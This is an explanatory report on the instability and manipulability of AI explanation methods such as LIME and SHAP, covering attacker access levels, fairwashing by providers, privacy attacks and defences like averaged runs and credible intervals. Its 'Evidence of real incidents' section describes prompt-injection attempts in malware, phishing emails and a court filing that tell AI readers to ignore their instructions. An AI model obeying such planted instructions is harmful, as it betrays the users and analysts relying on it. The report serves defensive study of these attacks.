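# How unstable or manipulable AI explanations can be exploited, and how to defend against it

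## How explanation tools work and why their instability is called a security problem

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. Most methods in wide use produce a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for how much it influenced the output. Security analysts use these scores to triage alerts, moderators to review posts, and auditors to look for bias. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. Both can treat the model as a black box, meaning they only need to send it inputs and record the outputs. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, counted 30,255 citations of the original LIME paper by February 2026.

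LIME can give different answers on two runs over the same input. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) concluded from this that "malicious actors can exploit this instability and force AI models to produce unfaithful explanations". The claim comes at the end of a preliminary analysis of how LIME's output changes with the number of samples, and it motivates the rest of the paper. Burger and colleagues do not say there who the actors are or what they would gain. Their own attack, an algorithm called XAIFooler, changes the explanation by replacing a few words of the input, rather than by exploiting the variation they had just measured.

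The worry is common. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already connected LIME's uncertainty to the question of when to trust an explanation. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) also motivate *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* by citing the stakes in drug prescriptions and legal disputes. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, from a Fraunhofer research institute and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, raise similar concerns in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. Whether the 2023 claim is right depends on how the tools compute their scores.

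### LIME on a four-word review

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a film review is positive. It starts at 0.5, subtracts 0.2 if the review contains "dull", and adds 0.4 if it contains both "great" and "acting". The review "dull plot, great acting" therefore scores 0.7. Someone who can only query the classifier can't see this rule, and LIME is meant to approximate it.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME works on text. LIME first makes altered copies of the review, 5,000 by default, by deleting words. For each copy, it randomly picks how many of the four words to delete, with every number from one to four equally likely, and then randomly picks which ones. It then runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.

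Each copy also gets a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more. With *s* deleted words out of *d* distinct ones, the weight is

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

where ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls off. At the default ν = 0.25 some of the copies look like this:

| Copy | Words deleted | Weight | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull plot, acting | great | 0.87 | 0.3 |
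| plot, great acting | dull | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| great acting | dull, plot | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| dull plot | great, acting | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| acting | dull, plot, great | 0.14 | 0.5 |

Finally LIME fits a surrogate model to these results. The surrogate is a linear formula with a constant and one coefficient per word, and the coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced LIME, wrote the whole thing as one minimisation:

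ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x the input, G the family of simple models, z an altered copy of x, and z′ the same copy written as ones for the words that remain and zeros for those removed. The sum is a squared error, weighted so that the surrogate g's errors on copies close to x count most. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite once the surrogate uses more than K words, which limits the explanation to K words. By default, the software also applies a mild penalty on large coefficients, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible at 5,000 copies.

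With unlimited copies of the review and no penalty, the coefficients are +0.26 for "great", +0.26 for "acting", −0.23 for "dull" and −0.03 for "plot". This summary is decent but slightly wrong, because "plot" has no effect on the classifier. A linear formula cannot reproduce a rule about two words occurring together, and part of the resulting error appears in the coefficient for "plot".

Now suppose LIME drew only five copies, four of which lack one word each. If the fifth lacks "dull" and "plot", the surrogate that fits all five exactly gives +0.4 to "great", +0.4 to "acting", −0.2 to "dull" and 0 to "plot". If the fifth lacks "great" and "acting" instead, the exact fit gives 0 to "great", 0 to "acting", −0.6 to "dull" and −0.4 to "plot". Changing one copy reduces the coefficients of "great" and "acting" to 0, even though the review and the classifier are the same. Both draws would have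 produced identical coefficients if the classifier had just added up a fixed score per word. The coefficients vary because the copies are drawn at random and the surrogate cannot express some of the classifier's behaviour.

Five copies is far too few. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, though real runs may need far fewer. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, but measurements by Burger and colleagues cast doubt on this for text. Using more copies also does not remove every source of variation. In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled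 way to choose the bandwidth.

### Kernel SHAP and gradient methods

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of weighted linear surrogate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, dropped the complexity penalty and chose the weights so that the coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps one word out of four the same weight as a copy that keeps three, whereas LIME would give the one-word copy about a sixth of the three-word copy's weight. The scores plus a base value must add up to the prediction. In the review, "great" and "acting" get +0.2 each, "dull" gets −0.2 and "plot" gets 0, which together with the base of 0.5 makes 0.7.

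An explanation tool can delete a word from a text, but most models cannot accept a loan application with the income missing. Kernel SHAP therefore fills the gaps from background data, a sample of other rows that usually comes from the training set. According to *Latent SHAP* (2022), the method keeps the applicant's own values for a chosen subset of features, takes the remaining values from each background row, and averages the model's predictions over the results. The scores depend heavily on the choice of background. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If higher income helps, an applicant who earns 40,000 gets a positive score for income against a background that averages 30,000, and a negative score against one that averages 50,000. *Explanation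 Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different backgrounds define different target values, so neither score is a bad estimate of the other. Drawing the background at random also adds ordinary noise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, found that this noise shrinks as the sample grows.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The plain version scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, written as g(f, x) = ∇f(x) in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023). For an image, this is how fast the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation uses no random sampling, so the same image and model always produce the same heatmap. But Noppel compares the surface of a deep network's output to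 rough terrain with steep edges and valleys, where the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope a short step away. This makes raw gradient maps look scattered, and a variant called SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the image. The slope can also miss a feature's influence. If the output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at a feature value of 3 is 0, even though setting the feature to 0 would remove its whole effect.

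### Stability, faithfulness and manipulability

An explanation method is stable if it gives nearly the same explanation for the same or nearly the same input. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Noppel and Wressnegger, collects several formal definitions of stability. One requires the distance between two explanations to stay below a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Inherent instability is variation in the explanation that comes from the method's own random sampling and settings, while the input and the model stay the same.

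Whether two explanations count as nearly the same depends on how similarity is measured. Burger, Walter and colleagues compared LIME's explanations of a patient's description of heartburn before and after two small edits ("lot" became "lots" and "vomit" became "puked"). "Heartburn" stayed in first place. Rank-biased overlap, a similarity score for ranked lists that can put most of the weight on the top positions, gave 0.75 out of 1. A version of Kendall's tau, which counts the positions where the lists disagree, gave 0.10. A report that a method is unstable therefore means little unless readers know which measure it used.

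Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the model's output. An explanation method can be stable without being faithful, or faithful without being stable. A method that returned identical scores for every input would be perfectly stable, but Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss it as useless. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided by race alone on real people's records but switched to a harmless rule on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. The resulting explanations made the classifiers appear unbiased. Running LIME again would not expose such a classifier, because each run sends it the same kind of artificial record.

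For the opposite case, suppose the correct Shapley value of a word is 0.2 and three runs return 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A single run may mislead its reader, but the average is correct. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proves that Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to the correct values with enough samples, and describes a variant whose expected value is correct at any sample size. These values are correct only for the chosen background data, so averaging more runs doesn't fix a poor choice of background.

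Manipulability is the extent to which someone who controls the input, the model or the explanation procedure can alter the explanation without a matching change in what drives the model's real outputs. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish targeted attacks, which aim to produce a particular explanation, from untargeted attacks, which aim to move the explanation as far as possible from the unmanipulated one. Untargeted attacks should require less control than targeted ones.

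Inherent instability is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulability. In the five-copy example, the reviewer has no control over which copies LIME draws, and so cannot decide whether the praise for the acting shows up. Someone who can rerun LIME and pick the result can influence this. Plain gradients never vary between runs, yet the earliest attack on explanations that Baniecki and Biecek found targeted gradient-based attributions. The 2023 claim goes straight from variation to exploitation, leaving out most of the argument needed to connect them.

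### The security argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument that unstable explanations are a security problem runs as follows:

1. Explanations vary on their own, or someone can move them.
2. An attacker can choose the direction in which they move.
3. Someone acts on the explanation.
4. Ordinary checks miss the change.

An attacker needs all four. They can't use random variation to produce a chosen explanation, a forged explanation doesn't affect any decision if nobody reads it, and the attack fails if the analyst's normal routine catches the forgery.

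Each premise rests on a different kind of evidence. Researchers can measure directly how much explanations change by running a method repeatedly or making small edits to the input, and the remaining disputes concern settings and similarity scores. Testing whether an attacker can control the direction of the change requires attack experiments. Researchers play the attacker with a chosen level of access, so a result holds for attackers with that access. Noppel offers a general reason to expect such attacks to work. Reducing a deep network's behaviour to a short list of scores requires heuristics, and anyone who knows the heuristic can use it to manipulate the explanation.

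The claim that someone acts on the explanation is about people and workplaces. *SoK* (2022), a different survey with the same abbreviation, covers explanations in computer security and lists model users, designers and adversaries among the people who use them. This shows that explanations have an audience, but not how much a false explanation would change what that audience does. Burger and colleagues argue that manipulated explanations would give content moderators the wrong signals, but their test on hate-speech detection measured the change in the explanations and involved no moderators.

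Whether an organisation notices a manipulated explanation depends on what it checks. An accuracy test will not detect an attack that changes a model's explanations but none of its predictions. A human reader might notice an odd explanation, but a competent forger would supply a plausible one. Noppel argues that forgeable explanations can therefore leave a system more vulnerable than having no explanations, because operators may accept a plausible one without scrutiny. Testing this claim requires experiments with operators as well as models, because it depends on how operators behave.

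## Who could manipulate an explanation, with what access, and what they would gain

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attackers by what they can change. Some control only the input, some control the model, and some run the whole system, including the explanation procedure and the report that users see. Of the 31 entries in their list of published attacks, 16 require control of only the input.

### Three levels of access

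The writer of a post controls its words, and a malware author controls the program that a detector will examine. This is the weakest form of access, because the attacker can't change the input freely. Noppel and Wressnegger write the usual limit as

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

where x is the original input, x̃ the altered one, d a measure of the distance between them, and ε the largest change the attacker can afford. For a photograph, ε might be the point at which a person would notice. Many attackers also control only part of the input. A spammer chooses the text of a message but not the age of the account that sends it. A malware author has to keep the program working after every change.

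Someone who controls the model can edit its internal weights, retrain it or replace it altogether. The buyer will probably test the result, so the manipulated model F̃ has to resemble an honest model F. One test compares their accuracy, and a stricter one compares their decisions case by case:

acc(F) − acc(F̃) ≤ ε

1 − P(F(x) = F̃(x)) ≤ ε

Suppose an honest model and a manipulated one are each right on 950 of 1,000 test cases but make their 50 mistakes on different cases. They have the same accuracy but disagree on 100 cases. Comparing their predictions case by case is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, but few buyers can run it because it requires an honest copy of the model. Neither test covers the explanations. An attacker might also change the model indirectly, by adding false examples to its training data, but Noppel and Wressnegger consider the importance of this route an open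 question. The one approach they describe surrounds each target case with poisoned examples, which is a lot of work if the attacker wants to alter only a few explanations.

Whoever runs the whole system has the most freedom to manipulate explanations. They can make decisions with the original model and compute the explanations from another. No test of the decisions will expose this, because the original model still makes them.

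Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, match attackers' roles to what they know and what they control. A developer knows the model's parameters and can change them. An auditor may know the training data but not the parameters, and can wrap the model in other software or adjust the settings of the explanation method. An ordinary user can usually only send inputs and read outputs. Auditors are included as possible attackers because they could be working for someone with an interest in the result.

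### Three aims

A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation looking normal. A dual attack changes both. Pairing each of these aims with each level of access gives nine combinations. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Access | Explanation changes, prediction stays | Prediction changes, explanation stays | Both change |
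|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A detector still flags a malicious program, but the explanation cites harmless features | An altered photo passes an identity check, and the heatmap still highlights the face | A filter passes an abusive post, and the explanation highlights only friendly words |
| Model | A supplier's phishing detector works well, but its explanations hide a crude shortcut | Files with a secret mark pass as harmless, and the explanation ignores the mark | Files with a secret mark pass as harmless, and the explanation credits a trusted publisher |
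| Whole system | A lender rejects applicants because of ethnicity and reports that income was the reason | A corrupt employee makes a face-recognition gate admit an accomplice and leaves a normal heatmap on record | A corrupt employee approves a friend's loan and files a report that credits a high income |

Some of these combinations are more natural than others. Keeping the explanation while changing the prediction works best with heatmaps, which show the parts of an image the model used. The same map can accompany a match or a mismatch, whereas a list of reasons for rejecting a loan would look strange next to an approval. The four published attacks that Noppel and Wressnegger list under system control all preserve the prediction, which makes sense because an operator who wants a different decision can often just make it.

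Requiring similar inputs to receive similar explanations makes it harder for an attacker to change an explanation without changing the prediction. But the same requirement helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction without changing the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that defences against different attackers can conflict, so a defender has to decide which attackers to expect.

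### What each party would gain

**A malware author** wants an analyst to dismiss a correct alert. Suppose a detector flags a phone app mainly because the app can send text messages, and the explanation shows this. If the author can make the explanation highlight a feature that many ordinary apps share instead, such as opening a web connection, the analyst may close the alert as a false alarm.

An author who can influence the detector would usually prefer that it raise no alert. So attacking the explanation only makes sense if the detector is harder to fool than the explanation method, or if the analyst is so busy that a plausible excuse is enough for them to dismiss the alert.

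Current evidence also suggests that the attack is difficult on the kind of data security teams use. Mia and Pritom tried six attacks on four tabular datasets covering phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops. Two of the attacks altered only the input, and both mostly failed:

- One searched for feature values that would push SHAP towards a chosen explanation. The new ranking of the features had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the old one, where 1 means no change.
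- The other targeted gradient-based explanations. It succeeded on 8% of the 50 samples from the online-shop data and on none from the other three datasets, and took between about 2 and 22 hours per dataset. Some of the altered inputs were impossible, such as a domain name with a fractional number of characters.

The gradient attack was originally reported to have a success rate of at least 97.5% on malware data. Mia and Pritom found no published code and rebuilt the attack from its description, which may explain some of the gap between their result and the original. Still, a malware author would face the same practical limits on which features can change and to what values.

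**A writer of abusive posts** has similar access but less to gain from manipulating the explanation. The writer wants the moderator to conclude that the filter made a mistake and restore the post, and an explanation that highlights only innocent words would help. But a moderator can read and judge a short post in seconds, whereas an analyst can't do that with a compiled program. The explanation matters more when the moderator is rushing or doesn't know the slang or context that makes the post abusive.

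**A supplier of a doctored model** wants to make a sale or keep a way into the customer's systems. Buyers who download a model or pay another company to train one are the most exposed. In the phishing data that Mia and Pritom used, every legitimate site and about half of the phishing sites had an HTTPS connection. HTTPS had the second-highest SHAP score in a model trained on these data. Phishers can get HTTPS easily, so a buyer would want to know that the detector relies on it. One of the attacks started with a model that ignored HTTPS and then swapped neighbouring scores depending on whether a site had it. HTTPS still affected the results, but its SHAP score was close to zero. SHAP exposed the feature in two other variants, so the supplier would have to choose the right one.

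**A lender or other provider** can manipulate explanations without breaking in, because it already controls the system. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) groups providers' motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and increasing profit. A bank that favours one demographic group could hide this by telling rejected applicants that a higher income would have got them the loan, which is a form of fairwashing. After a crash, a maker of self-driving cars could choose an explanation that blames the weather or another driver rather than a design flaw. A recruitment company could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and advertise a Python course beside the message.

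In one scenario from Goethals and colleagues, an employer gives the applicants it prefers short, practical advice on how to succeed next time, and tells older applicants to change things they can't change. The model may treat both groups identically, so an audit of its decisions would find nothing wrong. Goethals and colleagues mostly assume that the provider picks among explanations that are all technically correct, for instance by rerunning the method until a convenient one appears. They note that a provider might do this for a good cause, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce a stereotype. Their scenarios are hypothetical and do not show that any company has done this, but providers have the access and the motive, and it takes little work.

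**A competitor or litigant** might want a sound model to look as if it reasons badly. Burger, Walter and colleagues observe that suspect explanations can keep a model out of use for legal or social reasons, even if it outperforms the alternatives. They present this as a consequence of instability and don't name anyone who would cause it deliberately, but a competitor would have an obvious reason to. If the model is on sale, the competitor can buy access, run LIME on it with various settings and publish the most embarrassing result.

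A hostile critic who can run the explainer many times can exploit its inherent instability without altering the input or the model. If one run in a hundred produces an explanation that looks absurd, the chance of getting at least one in 500 runs is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The 2023 claim that malicious actors can exploit LIME's instability therefore fits a hostile critic better than it fits a malware author, who can't choose which run the analyst sees.

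According to *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023), courts accept a model's output as evidence only if a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case. A litigant who discredits that justification, for example by presenting an absurd explanation the tool produced, might get the output excluded. However, the other side can hire its own expert to rerun the tool and show that the explanation was unusual, so a misleading example would probably be believed for longer in a newspaper than in court. The litigant's criticism may also be partly fair, because the instability is real, although it is a fault of the explanation method and not necessarily of the model.

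### Where security teams rely on explanations

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and selected 75 on explanations in computer security. In 58% of those 75 papers, the explanations were meant to help the people who use a security model. Much of this help is for analysts in a security operations centre, who watch an organisation's networks for break-ins and work through a long queue of alerts. One dashboard shows them a simplified path through the model's decision and a list of the most important features, so they can discard false alarms faster. Malware analysts use feature scores to see why a detector flagged a program. Tools for finding vulnerabilities highlight the lines of code that the model classifies as dangerous. Developers also use explanations before deployment to check that a model has not learned a shortcut that will fail on new attacks.

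These figures count research projects, so they show what explanations are used for, but not how many teams depend on them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats a missed threat as far worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time while a missed threat can cause unlimited damage. It adds that filters in working systems typically have to suppress fewer than 2% of real threats. Suppose a filter is at that limit, suppressing two of 100 real threats and passing the other 98 to analysts. If forged explanations persuaded the analysts to dismiss five of those, the number of missed threats would rise from two to seven, and tests of the filter would show no change.

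Other mistakes do less harm per case but may be harder to trace. Malware researchers sort programs into families by similarity. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) warn in *Position* that very different explanations for members of one family could lead researchers to miss the connection. Inherent instability could cause this without an attacker. In vulnerability work, an explanation that highlights the wrong lines could lead a developer to rewrite harmless code and leave the flaw in place.

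When analysts in a university's security operations centre could choose to use an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports, they reused its output in the report that closed the alert in more than 90% of the cases. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) built the assistant during 14 months at the centre for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, and analysts had access to it for the last four.

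That high rate does not show blind trust, because the assistant's reports included log entries and screenshots that analysts could check. Banstola and colleagues think this ease of checking was the main reason for the uptake. The assistant used a language model, not LIME or SHAP, which give feature scores without such evidence. An analyst who reads that "sends text messages" contributed 0.8 to an alert can confirm that the app sends text messages, but can't easily confirm the 0.8.

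### Using explanations to steal data or copy models

Some attackers want an explanation to be accurate. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, to find out whether a person's record was in its training data, or to reconstruct private information. Explanations help these attackers because they reveal more than predictions do. For a linear model, the gradient at a single input is enough to recover all the weights. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, building a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. Withholding explanations from users does not always stop attackers, who can sometimes estimate them from the predictions. Unlike manipulation, these attacks threaten confidentiality rather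 than the truth of what the user reads. The defenses can conflict, because withholding explanations from outsiders protects the model but makes it harder for them to catch a dishonest provider.

### Evidence of real incidents

A search for cases outside research in which someone manipulated the output of LIME, SHAP or a similar method found none. The nearest relatives are attempts to influence language models that read files, emails or documents:

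- Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing text that tells any AI system analysing it to ignore its previous instructions. The trick failed against the models that the company tried, and the sample looked like a prototype.
- IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* covers phishing emails with long passages of hidden, harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel, which might make an AI filter judge the email safe. An engineer at the email security company Sublime Security had seen a few dozen distinct cases in a week, but none that worked.
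- Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* recounts how a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut hid instructions to AI readers in a court filing in July 2026, in tiny white type. The court sanctioned him.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that malware authors were still working on ways to obstruct AI analysis in October 2026. All of these attempts target a model's verdict or summary, not a feature attribution. But they show that criminals and litigants will try to influence an automated reader, even with a method that may not work.

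No attacks on explanation methods are known. If criminals were attacking them on a large scale, someone would probably have noticed by now, because failed attacks by malware authors and phishers leave files behind, which is how researchers found the hidden instructions. But a small number of attacks could easily go unnoticed. An instruction to ignore previous instructions is obvious once someone finds it, but a program altered to shift a few SHAP scores looks like any other program. If the attack succeeded and a breach followed, investigators would see that an analyst had closed a correct alert and might blame human error.

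The lack of known cases is weak evidence about whether providers manipulate explanations. A rejected loan applicant sees one explanation and cannot tell whether the lender generated twenty others first. The evidence would be in the lender's records, if it kept any, and finding it would take a regulator with access to the system or an employee willing to talk.

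## Random variation between runs, and repeated sampling as a defence

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP are inherently unstable, so a lender that generates twenty explanations for one rejected loan will often get different ones and can choose among them.

### Why the answers differ

In the film-review example, LIME's random copies changed the scores only because the classifier had a rule that a linear formula cannot express. Kernel SHAP has a similar weakness. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion, so for larger inputs Kernel SHAP uses a random sample of them. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that even a small sample gives exact values if the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature and the sampled subsets are varied enough. The sampling noise therefore comes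 from interactions between features. Using every subset would not remove the noise from random background rows.

Small samples make this variation worse, because every feature adds a coefficient to estimate from the same copies. LIME also tends to show only the top few features, so a small difference in the estimates can change which features appear. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trace part of the problem to LASSO, the regression technique that LIME often uses to choose those features. LASSO adds features one at a time, choosing the one most strongly correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. If two features are almost equally correlated, a slightly different set of copies can change which one LASSO adds.

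Correlated features often have almost equal importance. Suppose a tumour classifier receives both the perimeter and the area of a cell nucleus. The two measurements carry nearly the same information, so the model may rely on them about equally, in which case a little noise decides which ranks first. LIME also usually alters each feature independently, which *Want robust explanations?* (Jobson, 2022) and *Regional Explanations* (2026) both list as a cause of inconsistent explanations. Some of the altered copies will describe impossible nuclei with a large perimeter and a tiny area. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's outputs for them may be erratic.

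### How much explanations vary

Burger and colleagues ran LIME on three text classifiers with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies, and compared the resulting explanations with those made from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for short texts from a gender-bias dataset and 71.5% for film reviews. The film reviews were the longest texts, averaging 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 29 for the symptom descriptions and 11 for the gender-bias texts.

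These figures reflect changes in the number of copies as well as the random draw. A run with 1,000 copies is noisier than one with 5,000, so an analyst who always uses the default would probably see less variation. On film reviews, most of the instability occurred below 4,000 copies. When Burger and colleagues later fixed the number at 4,500, about four of the top five words stayed in the top five. They did little testing above 5,000 and left open what causes the instability.

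Several other studies kept the settings fixed and changed only the random draw. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained each of 120 income predictions from a random forest several times. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times on one breast-cancer case and 20 times on each of two intensive-care patients. A neural network had predicted the two patients' risk of sepsis from 600 values. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran Kernel SHAP five times on each of 9,000 credit records.

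| Study | Tool and sample | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, income | Kernel SHAP, 1,500 subsets, 12 features | Median rank correlation 0.997 |
| Patel, income | LIME, 5,000 copies, 12 features | Median rank correlation 0.944 |
| *Inpainting Insights* | LIME, top ten image regions | Concordance of rankings 0.889 out of 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, breast cancer | LIME, 1,000 copies, 30 features | Same leading feature in 61% of pairs of runs |
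| *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, credit | Kernel SHAP, 100 background rows, 10 features, neural network | Same leading feature in 57% of pairs of runs |
| Zhou and colleagues, sepsis | LIME, 1,000 copies, 600 features | Same leading feature in 37% and 31% of pairs of runs |

In Patel's data, the top three features typically did not change between runs, so a reader who only wants a shortlist would notice no difference. The alarming sepsis result came from only 1,000 copies, which is very few for 600 features. The credit result is harder to dismiss, because 100 background rows is a common choice and the tool could cover all 1,024 subsets. On two smaller datasets, the same type of network ranked its usual top feature first in about 96% of runs.

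A good stability score on one model may not carry over to another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) scored LIME's stability on a range of datasets with two kinds of classifier, and the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.43. A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. On the credit data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of borderline predictions, possibly because the scores were all small and close together.

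Retraining the model can change explanations far more than rerunning the explanation tool. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined the order of 435 pairs of features. The order was unstable for 47 pairs when Kernel SHAP was rerun on one model with 50 background rows, and for 380 pairs across 20 separately trained neural networks. Someone who can retrain the model therefore has many more rankings to choose from.

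### Picking a convenient run

Suppose a lender's model relies on an applicant's postcode and income. With unlimited perturbed copies of the applicant's data, LIME would give postcode a weight of 0.30 and income a weight of 0.25. In practice, each estimated weight has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lender would rather tell the applicant that income mattered most.

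The estimated gap between the two weights averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. Income ranks first in about 24% of single runs. If the lender is allowed to run the tool ten times and pick one result to show, the chance of getting at least one such run is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. If it has to average the ten runs instead, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.022, and income ranks first only about 1.3% of the time.

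The result depends heavily on how close the two features are:

| Weights with unlimited copies | One run reverses the order | At least one of ten does | The average of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.29 | 44% | 99.7% | 33% |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 24% | 94% | 1.3% |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 8% | 56% | 0.0004% |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.2% | 2.3% | practically never |

Choosing among runs can change the order of features with nearly equal importance, but it is a poor way to hide a dominant feature. A lender whose model relies almost entirely on postcode would need another method to hide that. Features of nearly equal importance are common, though. In the breast-cancer test, the same two features always ranked first and second. The 61% agreement on the top feature means that one ranked first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in five, so anyone who preferred the usual runner-up could have got it into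 first place after about four tries.

A rule that lenders must average ten runs can also fail, because a lender might repeat the whole batch until it gets the average it wants. If each batch has a 1.3% chance of producing a reversed average, the lender would need about 55 batches, or 550 runs, for an even chance of getting one. Requiring 40 runs per batch would raise that to about 180,000 batches. Larger averages make this strategy impractical, but it is simpler to have someone other than the lender do the runs, or to fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of them all.

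### The cost of more samples

Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size:

standard error = σ / √n

Here σ measures how noisy a single sample is, and n is the number of samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Ten runs of 5,000 samples are together about as accurate as one run of 50,000, as long as the tool doesn't pick a new set of features for each run. The separate runs also show how much the answer varies.

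Theory gives the same rate but doesn't help much in choosing n. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a number of copies proportional to d⁷/ε² is enough to get within ε of the coefficients LIME converges to, where d is the number of image regions. A similar theorem in *GLIME* (2023) has a factor of 2⁴ᵈ, which grows sixteenfold with every added feature. Both are worst-case guarantees, and they differ too much for an analyst to judge from them whether 5,000 copies are enough.

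LIME queries the model once for each copy, so ten default runs take 50,000 queries. Kernel SHAP needs a query for each combination of a subset and a background row, so 1,024 subsets and 100 rows come to about 100,000 queries per explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, one run over the 9,000 credit records took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per record, and five runs took five times as long.

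Running the tool ten or even a hundred times is practical for a single disputed loan. But a security team with 10,000 alerts a day would need 500 million queries a day to run LIME ten times per alert. It makes more sense to run the tool once or twice on routine alerts and save the repeated runs for cases where a decision depends on the explanation.

Better sampling can reduce the computation needed. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) changes Kernel SHAP so that it never draws the same subset twice. The sampling error then falls to zero once the tool has covered every subset, instead of shrinking forever at the square-root rate. The method also estimates the remaining error from the sample it already has.

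### Intervals and automatic stopping

A single score of 0.30 doesn't show whether a second run would return 0.29 or 0.15. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach a credible interval to every score. Both tools treat the model's output on each copy as a linear formula plus a random error, and calculate which coefficients are plausible given the copies drawn so far. The central estimate is the same as the ordinary tool's.

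For BayesLIME, 95% intervals built from 100 copies contained the scores obtained from 10,000 copies between 91% and 97% of the time across 13 datasets. For BayesSHAP, the range was 88% to 98%. The intervals are therefore good predictions of what a much longer run would return, but this test does not show whether the longer run is right about the model.

The same framework estimates how many more copies a user needs:

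G = 4s² / ( π̄ · (W / z)² ) − S

S is the number of copies drawn so far, s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error on them, π̄ is their average weight, W is the margin of error the user will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and 200 copies drawn, a margin of 0.02 requires about 570 more copies and a margin of 0.01 about 2,870 more. On images of a handwritten "4", the number needed for the strictest margins ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any fixed default will be too many for some inputs and too few for others. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues also tried choosing the copies whose outputs the surrogate was least sure of. Explanations of dog photographs then settled within a few hundred queries, whereas random copies took more than 1,000.

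Readers can easily mistake overlapping intervals for a tie. After ten runs in the lending example, the 95% interval for postcode is about 0.27 to 0.33 and the one for income is about 0.22 to 0.28. These overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero, so the order is fairly well settled. If the order matters, the tool should report an interval for the difference.

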